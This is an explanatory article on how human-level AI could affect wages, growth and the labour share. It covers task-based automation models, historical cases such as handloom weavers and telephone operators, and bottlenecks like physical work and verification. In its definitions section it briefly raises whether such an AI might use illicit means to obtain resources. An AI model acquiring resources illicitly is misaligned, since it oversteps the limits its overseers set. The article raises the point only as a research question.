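# Economic impacts of human-level AI: wages, growth and the return on AI investment

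## What "human-level AI" means in economic terms

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly everything a person can do. Much of the income in a modern economy is pay for people's work, so human-level AI would affect wages, how fast output grows and who owns the proceeds. Because nobody had built it by December 2026, research on its effects relies on economic theory, the record of earlier machines and data from the AI systems now in use.

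The research project AI Impacts keeps a list of questions about advanced AI that people can usefully work on today, including "What are the likely economic impacts of human-level AI?" The project says that clearer views on such questions might improve estimates of the social returns to AI investment, meaning its value to everyone and not only to investors. Estimating these returns requires some view of the impacts. Suppose a research programme brings human-level AI forward by one day. If such AI would add $10 trillion a year to the world's output, that day is worth about $27 billion. If it would add $100 billion a year, the day is worth about $270 million. If it would do more harm than good, the programme has a negative social return, even if its investors profit.

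### At any cost and at human cost

In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published in 2018 as *How well can we actually predict the future?*, Grace distinguished a machine that does what a person does for a billion dollars an hour from one that does it at a person's price. She complained that people who talk about human-level AI often leave it unclear which one they mean.

*Human-Level AI* (AI Impacts, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of human-level AI. Human-level AI at any cost can do what a person can do, regardless of its speed or running cost. Human-level AI at human cost can do the same in the same situations, for no more than the person costs. The second kind is the one that matters for jobs and very fast economic growth, because employers consider cost. The first still matters for other questions, such as how people would react to the news that it exists, or whether it would use illicit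 means to get resources.

If an hour of work costs an employer $40 and an AI system can do it just as well for $4,000, the system is human-level if cost is ignored, but no employer would use it. If its running cost halves every year, it will match the $40 wage cost once it has fallen a hundredfold, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6 years. The starting price matters less than one might guess, since Grace's billion-dollar machine would need a little under 25 years at the same pace. If the cost halved only every two years, the wait would double.

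AI Impacts was wary of basing a forecast on this kind of calculation. Few computer applications of the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggested a short gap between the two kinds of human-level AI. But some cost much more, and an early system might be far slower than a person, so falling hardware prices would not be enough to determine the date.

Three of the project's hard cases show problems with the definition besides price. In one, a machine takes over all hairdressing and gives everybody a slightly worse haircut, very cheaply. If human-level means equal quality, this machine falls short, but hairdressers still lose their work. If it means anything a buyer would prefer to the human version, many existing machines qualify, which nobody intends. Wages depend on the buyer's choice. A customer who can pay $3 instead of $30 will switch unless the better cut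 is worth the extra $27, so economic effects can arrive before the machine meets a strict definition.

Some diners may always prefer a human waiter, in which case AI would never fully compete for that job. AI Impacts treats this as a reason not to define human-level AI as able to replace people in every useful skill, since a small group's taste in waiters would matter little. That is right as long as such preferences account for a small share of spending.

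Market value alone cannot define human-level AI. A laboratory may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, which would make the microscope "super-human" by that measure, but it has no agency and does not replace any particular worker. The project instead defines human-level AI as a machine at least as good as a person at each skill. One drawback, which the project accepts, is that much of what people predict about such a machine may come true before it exists.

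Another consequence of requiring a machine to match people at every skill is that the first human-level machine will be well above human level at most of them, because skills improve at different rates. A system may already do arithmetic millions of times faster than a person and translate as well as a professional while it still misjudges which experiment is worth running. By the time its judgement matches a person's, its other abilities will be at least as good as they were, and probably better.

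The project's surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 defined "high-level machine intelligence" as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition therefore depends on cost as well as performance. It excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and concerns feasibility rather than adoption.

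Even so, the wording shifted the forecasts by about 75 years. Grace told Wiblin and Harris that the 352 researchers who replied in 2016 gave AI even odds of being able to do all tasks in about 45 years, and of fully automating all occupations in about 120 years. Occupations are made of tasks, so the second date should not be later. Grace guessed that "task" made people think of something that takes five minutes, whereas "surgeon" made them think of managing a long operation. The forecasts are a decade old and their dates have little value now, but the gap still matters because being able to do each task in a job is different from being able to do the whole job.

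Economists' definitions also differ. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. The definition does not include physical work or the AI's price.

### How close the systems of late 2026 come

In late 2026, AI is often cheap enough to do paid computer work but usually not good enough. The most direct evidence is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects. They took professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Within a year, Anthropic's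 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports.

The AI's budget was at most $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for other models, far below the average human fee, but AI is not yet the cheaper option. A client who spends the full $150 on Fable 5 and hires a freelancer whenever it fails pays about $683 a project on average, $50 more than if they had hired the freelancer from the start. To break even, the success rate would have to reach about 24%, assuming that success does not depend on the project's price and that checking costs nothing. Checking does cost something, because automated judges can be too lenient to replace human evaluators. One that the Center for AI Safety tried passed 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. The projects also leave out physical labour and direct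 dealings with clients, so the share of all work that AI could take over is smaller than these rates suggest.

Tests on salaried work support the same conclusion. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own research organisation and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements, and the organisation would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Yet Fable 5.1 did one basic charting task well enough that the staff dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. When Hong tried the newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none met the standard for employees. A larger test by Google DeepMind and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis covers 200 tasks from 83 occupations, and each task would take a specialist three to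 eight hours. According to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), Fable 5.2 did best, meeting 56.6% of the harder requirements, and a Google model came within about two points of it at less than a sixth of the cost.

Prices are falling quickly too. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional assignments at less than a third of the cost per task.

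Physical work is further off, and one experiment there illustrates the distinction between the two costs. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes how GPT-6.2 Astra directed robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, at $164.34 in AI processing per attempt. With better control software, the same model succeeded every time, at $12.72 per attempt. A person paid $40 an hour who needs ten seconds for the job costs about 11 cents. So although one software change cut the robot's cost thirteenfold, it still costs more than a hundred times as much as the person. That is almost exactly the ratio at which the $4,000 machine started.

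### Output, wages and the ease of replacing people

How a cheaper or better machine changes pay depends on how it combines with the people and equipment already at work. Economists describe this with a production function, which gives the output for any quantities of inputs. Trammell and Korinek write it as Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and, here, the computing capacity that runs AI.

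Picture a town that makes only bread. Its 100 workers and 100 machines bake 1,000 loaves an hour, according to the function

Y = 10 × K^0.4 × L^0.6

One more worker would raise output from 1,000 loaves to about 1,006. The extra six loaves are the marginal product of labour, the output added by one more unit of labour. One more machine would add four. In a competitive market, marginal product sets pay, because a rival bakery would hire away any worker who got less, and a bakery that paid more would lose money on its last hire and cut staff. So the workers earn 600 loaves in total and the owners of the machines earn 400. Together these payments equal the whole output, as they always do when doubling both inputs doubles output. The labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is 60%.

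Labour productivity is output per hour of work, here ten loaves. Total factor productivity is the output obtained from given amounts of labour and capital together, represented by the multiplier at the front of the formula. If the town buys another 100 machines, it bakes about 1,320 loaves, and labour productivity rises to 13.2 while the multiplier stays at 10. If instead the original people and machines bake 1,100 loaves because somebody finds a better way to run the ovens, the multiplier rises to 11.

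The remaining concept does most of the work in arguments about AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If labour becomes 10% dearer relative to machines, a town with an elasticity of 0.5 uses about 5% more machines per worker, and a town with an elasticity of 2 uses about 21% more. Below 1 each input limits the other, and above 1 they are good substitutes. The bread formula above has an elasticity of exactly 1. A more general version lets it vary:

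Y = 1,000 × [0.4 × (K/100)^ρ + 0.6 × (L/100)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

At 100 workers and 100 machines every version gives the same 1,000 loaves, the same wage of six and the same 60% share. They part company when the town doubles its machines to 200 and keeps its 100 workers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loaves an hour | Wage, in loaves | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,250 | 9.4 | 75% |
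| 1 | 1,320 | 7.9 | 60% |
| 2 | 1,359 | 7.0 | 51% |
| Perfect substitutes | 1,400 | 6.0 | 43% |

The more easily machines replace workers, the more bread the town gains and the less of that gain goes to wages. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the extra machines require workers, who are scarce, so pay rises by more than half. At this elasticity, the town's 100 workers can never produce more than 1,667 loaves, however many machines it buys. With an elasticity above 1, output has no such limit and can grow by adding machines alone. These results assume that everyone who wants work finds it at the going wage. Trammell and Korinek consider this assumption harmless for the past century but doubtful if wages were to fall a long way.

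Human-level AI at human cost would push the economy towards the bottom row, since an employer could replace any worker outright. The estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite, from a variety of periods and settings, are nearer the top, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. But those estimates reflect machines that could do some of a worker's tasks and needed a person for the rest.

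## When machines take over some tasks: lost work, cheaper output and new jobs

Machines rarely take over a whole job at once, so a single figure for how easily they replace workers leaves out important detail. Economists therefore often describe production as a list of tasks and ask whether labour or capital does each one. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the example of a shirt. The tasks include designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, keeping the accounts and selling the shirt. Either labour or capital, which includes software, can do each task.

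Automation, in their sense, means that capital becomes able to do a task that only people could do before. Replacing a loom with a faster one does not count, since no task moves from people to machines. In their model, automation can raise or lower demand for labour, but improvements like the faster loom always raise it, because cheaper cloth means more shirts for people to design and sell.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

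When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it have to crowd into the tasks that remain, which is called the displacement effect. But firms automate to save money, and the savings make their output cheaper. Customers buy more of it, or spend the difference on something else, and people have to do the parts of that extra production that machines cannot. This is called the productivity effect.

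Total pay equals output multiplied by the labour share. Automation raises output and cuts the labour share, so total pay rises only if output grows by enough to make up for the smaller share. In the model the labour share is

1 / [1 + ((1 − Γ)/Γ) × (r/w)^(1 − σ)]

Here Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. The terms r and w are the costs of a machine and a worker relative to what each gets done. Automation lowers Γ, and Acemoglu and Restrepo show that this reduces the labour share whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 1, the last term equals 1 and the labour share is Γ.

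Γ can also rise. Computers took over some office work, but they also created new work for people in programming, database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. Such new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, and in their account they explain why two centuries of mechanisation did not confine workers to an ever smaller part of the economy.

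The mechanisation of American farming shows how these effects combine. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-drawn reapers and harvesters replaced manual labour, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. Farming was then about a third of the economy, yet demand for labour across the economy rose. Production moved towards industry, which used more labour, and labour's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890 as factories created new kinds of job.

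Whether the displacement effect or the productivity effect is larger depends on how much money the machine saves. A machine that does a task for a tenth of the worker's wage frees a lot of money to spend on other things, while one that barely undercuts the worker frees almost none, though the worker loses the task in both cases. A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for wages than a brilliant one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the mediocre kind "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example.

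Automation also saves more where labour is scarce and expensive. This may be why robots seem to have harmed workers less in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing fast, than in the United States. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

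### A worked example

Suppose that σ is 1, that the economy has one worker and K machines, and that machines do a share a of the tasks. Output is

Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), with L = 1

and the wage is the worker's share of it, (1 − a) × K^a. An invention now raises a from 0.4 to 0.5.

| Machines per worker | Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 60% |
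| 10 | 0.5 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.74 | 1.04 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The labour share falls by a sixth in both economies, so output has to grow by a fifth for the worker to break even. With ten machines it grows by 26% and the wage rises. With four it grows by only 15% and the wage falls. The break-even point is about 6.2 machines. (The full task model multiplies output by a further term, which brings that point down to about five and changes neither result.)

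The number of machines matters because it determines their price. Before the invention, a worker costs 15 times as much as a machine in the first economy and six times as much in the second, so giving a task to machines saves more in the first.

The example is more pessimistic than necessary because it holds the number of machines fixed. In the economy with four machines, the invention raises each machine's earnings by 44%. If investors then build more machines until earnings per machine return to their original level, the economy ends up with about 8.2 machines and a wage of 1.44, well above the original 1.04. The labour share stays at 50%. On this view, the worker's loss lasts as long as it takes people to save and build the extra machines, which could be a few years or most of a career.

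Other models give a less hopeful result. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as firms gather data, and firms then automate more tasks. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate. When tasks are good substitutes, firms can leave some of them to people permanently, and the productivity effect keeps wages growing.

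### A falling labour share and rising wages

In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) tried to find which row of the table is closest to the economies of the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. When automation lowers the labour share, it also raises output per hour, so the wage may be highest at some particular labour share. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this wage-maximising share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work.

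In the worked example, the best labour share for the worker is 1/ln K, where K is the number of machines. With ten machines this is 43%, so a fall in the labour share from 60% to 50% moves it closer to the best level. With four machines the best level is 72%, so the same fall moves the share further from it.

Autor and Kausik then fitted a production function to data on output, hours, capital and labour shares, covering 1954 to 2019 for the United States and roughly 1995 to 2021 for the other countries. They estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the others, and conclude that the labour share is above its best level in all twelve countries. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by about 2.4%. The American labour share fell by about 0.1% a year over the period, which added roughly a quarter of a percent to wages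 each year, or 16% of all wage growth. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly, and by the same method this held wage growth back by about 6%.

Autor and Kausik note two limits to their result. It concerns the average wage, which can rise while many people's wages fall. It also assumes that new technology or more capital drove the labour share down in a competitive economy. If firms instead gained the power to charge more or pay less, a falling labour share would mean lower wages. Economists disagree about how much of the fall has that cause.

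The estimate also depends on the unit used to measure capital, because its formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work. Autor and Kausik count capital in dollars, and their American figure implies something like $180 of capital per hour. If they counted the same capital in thousands of dollars, the logarithm would be negative, and the formula, with the same σ, would show wages falling by about 2% for each 1% fall in the labour share. The worked example avoids this problem because its unit of capital is a machine that does as much of a task as one worker, whereas a dollar of capital has no such link to tasks. So the theorem is a good reason not to treat a falling labour share as proof of falling wages, but the 16% estimate deserves little weight.

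### Weavers, telephone operators and bank tellers

Historical evidence of these effects does not depend on a production function. English cotton workers experienced the productivity effect and then the displacement effect within about a generation. From the 1770s, spinning machines made yarn faster and cheaper than people could spin it at home. Home spinners lost their trade, but weavers were needed for the extra yarn, and many of the spinners became handloom weavers.

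A power loom could produce as much as 10 to 20 handweavers, and the factories that housed the looms created few jobs for the weavers to move into. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that handloom workers in the cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 by 1820. Factory workers earned around 120 pence, and their pay hardly grew in real terms between 1806 and 1835. The weekly figures are not adjusted for changes in prices, so they do not measure exactly how much poorer the weavers became.

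The collapse changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book conceding that it could "render the population redundant". His earlier view had fitted the spinning machines well enough, because weavers gained from cheap yarn as long as machines could not weave.

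Telephone operators are a cleaner test, because one machine replaced one job and newspapers recorded the date in each city. In 1920, most local calls in the United States went through an operator, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4% of employed young, white, American-born women were operators. AT&T, which dominated the telephone business and was the country's largest employer, then began to install switching equipment that let callers dial numbers themselves. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

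*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 smaller cities that switched to dial telephone service by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. The number of young women working as telephone operators dropped by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 existing operators through the census over ten years, using family trees from a genealogy website to follow women whose names had changed when they married. They compared the operators with working women of the same age and background from the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have a job of any kind. Among women of all ages who still had a job, the switch made a move to a lower-paying occupation about 10 points more likely.

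The young women who came after them did better. After a switch, the share of 16- to 25-year-olds in work changed by 0.03 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so a loss equal to the 0.66 points' worth of jobs that the switch removed is just within that range. The changes in the jobs young women held are more reassuring. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 points, while waitressing gained 0.8 and typing and secretarial work gained 0.5. Secretaries earned about as much as operators had, but waitresses earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, but could not rule out a change of 10%.

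New work seems to explain this recovery. Cheaper output does not, because telephone charges usually went up when a city switched to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The productivity effect was therefore close to zero, and by the logic of so-so technologies young women should have lost out. But most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had never employed a secretary before, as when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. Employment did fall after a switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where few firms were looking for new ways to use people.

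US bank tellers are the most familiar case of the productivity effect inside a single occupation. Cash machines, which spread from the 1970s, took over the routine handling of cash, and bank staff moved towards what Wladawsky-Berger (2024) calls relationship banking, such as selling credit cards, loans and mortgages. Tellers' jobs still held up for decades, partly because branches with fewer tellers were cheaper to run, so banks could open more branches. If cash machines cut the number of tellers in each branch by a third, banks would need 50% more branches to employ the same number. Tellers' jobs declined later, as customers began banking online and by phone and had less reason to visit a branch.

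The same reasoning explains why some occupations grow as they become more productive. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) point out that the United States had 11 times more programmers in 2020 than in 1970, and 8 times more airline pilots, despite huge gains in productivity. People bought far more software and air travel as prices fell, but they did not eat far more food, so rising farm productivity cut the number of US agricultural jobs to a quarter of its 1940 level by 2020.

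### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Operators who became medical stenographers were part of a much larger shift into new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) found that most Americans now work in job specialties that have appeared since 1940. Cuéllar and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the work, put the share at 63% in 2018.

The 63% figure comes from an index of about 30,000 job titles that the Census Bureau uses to classify what people write on their forms. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions and counted the new titles. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. People painted nails and wired buildings before 1940, and much of the new work is a specialised form of something older. The 63% therefore doesn't mean that most people do things nobody did in 1940, though their jobs do call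 for skills that few people had then.

New work also tends to pay better. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), a later paper by the same economists, attributes this to expertise. Few people have mastered a new specialty, so those who have can charge more. New tasks can therefore raise workers' pay as well as fill the hours that machines have freed.

Automation itself does not seem to create new jobs. Autor and colleagues matched the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 to descriptions of occupations. Some inventions improve or extend what an occupation produces, as a new way to strengthen fingernails does for nail technicians. Others do the occupation's work, as wash-and-wear fabric does for laundry workers. Occupations with many inventions of the first kind gained new job titles and employment. Inventions of the second kind reduced employment and brought no new titles.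 Autor and colleagues tracked new titles within the affected occupation, whereas the telephone study found new work for young women in other trades in the same city, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

The two kinds of invention can therefore fall out of step, and in the United States they seem to have done so. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the growth of total pay per head into its sources:

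| Effect on total pay per head, per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Shifts between industries and changes in the relative cost of labour account for the small remainder. In the four decades after the Second World War, new tasks almost exactly offset automation. Over the next three decades, automation sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly, which reduced labour demand by about 10% in total. Slower productivity growth reduced it even more, as one would expect if much of the recent automation was so-so.

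These figures are indirect estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how much of the change in each industry's labour share the costs of labour and capital could explain, assuming a σ of 0.8. They counted any unexplained fall as displacement and any unexplained rise as new tasks. The results are consistent with separate measures of automation and new work. However, a weaker union or a more powerful employer would also lower an industry's labour share, and the method would count that change as automation. The patent study supports the general direction of the estimates, also finding that automation has eroded employment more strongly since 1980, while the job-creating effect of inventions that extend occupations has not strengthened.

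### Whether it will work out again

People have feared mass unemployment from machines for more than two centuries, yet most people who want work still have it. Many economists and technologists infer that AI will follow the same course. The record supports this argument, because at each stage doubters could not have named the jobs that came next, such as medical stenographer.

But whole economies have fared better than the people whose work the machines took over. Handloom weavers did not recover, and older operators were less likely to work again. Economies adjusted mostly because the next generation found other work, which does little to help a forty-year-old with an obsolete skill.

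The operators' successors also had favourable conditions. The switch removed less than 2% of young women's jobs in a city and affected a single occupation, while offices everywhere were hiring. AI may affect many occupations at once. International Monetary Fund economists cited by Knowable Magazine estimate that it could affect up to 40% of jobs. If displaced secretaries, accountants and programmers all look for new work in the same few years, the telephone study is a poor guide to how quickly employers would find uses for them. Evidence from the Depression cities suggests that the speed depends heavily on how strong demand is at the time.

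The argument also depends on new tasks going to people. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that some new tasks suit capital better, and they exclude these from the reinstatement effect because such tasks don't restore labour's share. So far, people have usually been able to do new tasks long before machines could. A worker can learn to repair solar panels in months, while engineers might need decades to build a machine that does the same, if they manage it at all.

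The length of that head start can matter more than the number of new tasks. Suppose that each year firms invent new tasks equal to 1% of all tasks, the same number of old tasks disappear, and people keep each new task for 60 years before machines take it over. People then do 60% of all tasks, and if σ is 1 they earn 60% of income. If machines instead take over each new task after five years, people do only 5% of tasks, even though firms invent new ones just as fast. To keep the labour share at 60%, firms would then have to invent new tasks equal to 12% of all tasks each year.

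A labour share of 5% need not mean a low wage. In the worked example, a worker with ten machines and a 60% share earns 1.51. With a 5% share, the same worker would earn as much with about 36 machines, because output would be 12 times as large. Wages can therefore stay good as labour's share shrinks if machines multiply quickly enough, but workers would then depend on capital growth far more than they do now.

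Models based on past estimates tend to give reassuring results on wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, Wabenga Yango (2026) models AI as a separate kind of capital and finds that better AI raises wages unless it replaces labour very easily. For wages to fall, the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour would have to be well above standard estimates, which Wabenga Yango considers implausible. This is a fair reading of the evidence on robots and software, but those machines still needed people for some of the work.

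Human-level AI that cost no more than human workers would remove people's head start in new tasks altogether, because by definition it could learn them as well as a person could. Firms might invent tasks faster than ever, but people would have no advantage in them, just as horses had none in the new work that came with engines. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, told Knowable Magazine that AI able to do any cognitive task could leave "few unique economic roles for human workers". AI that could not do physical work or lacked good judgement would still leave people some tasks, and their wages would depend on how badly the rest of the economy needed those tasks done.

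## The tasks that remain: bottlenecks and work people want done by people

When machines do most tasks, the few left to people can matter more than all the others. If production needs every task, the tasks machines cannot do limit total output, and the people who do them can charge more. Economists call these tasks bottleneck work. For output to keep growing, this work has to expand or become ever more expensive.

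### How much free work adds

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the bread town's output had a ceiling however many machines it bought, and the same arithmetic works for tasks. Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for a share a of all spending, and lets the economy produce x times as much of them while the quantity of every other task stays the same. If the elasticity between the two groups of tasks is 0.5, output becomes

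Y = 1 / (a/x + 1 − a)

times what it was. When AI makes its tasks free, x has no limit, a/x disappears and output settles at 1/(1 − a). So if AI makes tasks with half of all spending free, output only doubles. If the tasks have a tenth of spending, it rises 11%. Most of the gain also comes early. In the first case, a tenfold increase in the quantity of AI's tasks raises total output by 82%, and a thousandfold increase raises it by 99.8%.

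| Share of spending on the tasks AI makes free | Total output | Pay of those who do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | up 11% | up 23% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

Pay rises faster than output because the remaining tasks also take a larger share of income. In the middle row, the people who do these tasks used to earn half of the economy's income. The other tasks now cost nothing, so these people earn all of the income, which has doubled.

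The table leaves out the workers who used to do the tasks that AI now does for free. Suppose there are 100 workers, 50 on each half of the tasks. If the displaced 50 can learn the remaining tasks, output doubles again and all 100 earn four times what they did. If they cannot, they earn nothing while the other 50 earn far more than before. These gains also depend on AI's work being plentiful. If AI produced only as much as the displaced workers used to, and its owners charged for it, moving everyone into the remaining tasks would cut pay by 56%. Pay returns to its original level once AI doubles the supply of the tasks it has taken over.

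The effect of bottlenecks depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the tasks that account for half of spending became free, output would rise by 26% with an elasticity of 0.25, 16-fold with 0.8 and 512-fold with 0.9. Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity of 0.92 for the United States, but between capital and labour rather than between tasks. If the elasticity between tasks were that high, bottlenecks would not limit output much.

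There is some reason to think it is lower. The economist William Baumol observed that an orchestra needs as many players as it ever did but has to pay them enough to keep them from other jobs, so concerts become more expensive as factories become more productive. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggested that this "cost disease" may limit how much AI raises growth. The opposite has happened with computing. Dwarkesh Patel recalled in his interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that the world has perhaps a quadrillion times more transistors than it once did, but the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen.

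### Weak links in production

A failed seal in a rocket booster destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although almost everything else on the shuttle worked. A firm that designs a good product but cannot get the parts has a similar problem. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks that hold back production in this way weak links, and use them to explain past growth and what AI might add to it.

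In their account, automation raises productivity because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. They estimate that in the United States, capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. An earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution published as *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put a similar gap at 5 points or more, so the number is not settled. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to a summary of their work by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series.

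Weak links then slow growth. Suppose an economy has fixed numbers of people and machines, and spending starts out evenly split between them. If machines improve by 4% a year and people by 1%, output initially grows by 2.5% a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, machine tasks become so cheap that after 50 years they receive only 19% of spending, and growth falls to about 1.6%. Machines have to keep taking over new tasks to keep growth steady.

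Automating the last tasks brings the largest gains. If automated tasks become free, automating the first 50% of spending doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, therefore argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back output, have been automated. In his simulations with Tonetti, explosive growth may occur, but weak links delay it by about 75 years.

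That delay depends on assumptions about which tasks are automated and when. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the slides for a January talk, gives the main assumption used to interpret the historical record, which is that the tasks firms newly automate are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. A blogger's reply, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects to another assumption, that production needs a fixed set of tasks. Firms can also change which tasks they need. Email, for example, removed the need for most letters rather than automating their delivery. The blogger also expects AI to be more general than Jones does. In Jones's fastest scenario, the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%.

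But people have proved hard to remove from production entirely. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the review of growth models, told Patel that "nothing has yet been completely automated" if you count the whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, capital's share of the value is only around 50%, because people help make the machines that make the machines. He does expect AI to bring the first goods that need no labour at any stage.

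### Physical work

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting bottleneck. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which people can do remotely, and physical tasks, which include surgery and classroom teaching even though they also take thought. Intelligence tasks are a large group, since 60% of American workers could telework at the height of the pandemic.

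Kording and Marinescu argue that intelligence and physical work are complements, so extra intelligence adds less and less to output. For example, a better recipe still needs someone to cook it, and it won't make dinner ten times more enjoyable. In their model, AI gradually takes over intelligence tasks. For the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, they use estimates for capital and labour in manufacturing, which are below 1.

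In the baseline simulation, wages first rise and then fall. Early on, cheaper intelligence raises the value of everything used alongside it. But each step of automation also pushes people into physical work, where they share a limited stock of vehicles, kitchens and hospital beds. In the bread town, doubling the workforce without adding machines cuts the wage from 6 loaves to about 4.5. The value of physical output would have to rise by about a third to offset that, and late in the simulation it does not.

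Wages need not fall, even under these assumptions. If the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation phase and level off sometime after AI has replaced everyone in intelligence tasks. If virtual products are good substitutes for physical ones and AI capital doubles only every two years, wages rise, fall, and then can grow without limit after automation is complete. Wages fall most sharply when people readily accept virtual products in place of physical ones, because virtual products can then replace physical work too.

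Intelligence can also improve physical production itself, which the argument leaves out. Chemists multiplied the harvest from the same fields by learning to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. AI that designs better robots, or better factories for making them, would loosen the limit assumed in the simulations. Kording and Marinescu's case depends on robots improving much more slowly than software. That has been true so far, and it gives people time, though how much is uncertain.

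### Checking what machines produce

Someone has to check whether AI's work is good. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing is quickly lowering the cost of automation, but human time and attention limit verification, so AI can do more and more work that people don't have the capacity to check. They point out that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds.

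Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to draft a contract and two to check a draft. If AI's drafts were always right, the lawyer could handle five times as many contracts, but no more than that, even if the drafts were free. If half the drafts pass, the lawyer spends an average of four hours checking for each good one, and the gain falls to 2.5 times. If fewer than one in five pass, the lawyer would be faster writing the contracts alone.

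Checking AI answers used to be an extreme bottleneck in research mathematics. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that Google DeepMind ran its system Aletheia on 700 open problems in December 2025 and only 6.5% of its answers were useful, so experts had to read about 15 answers to find each useful one. Success rates have risen a lot since then. One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, written in late 2026, describes how a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

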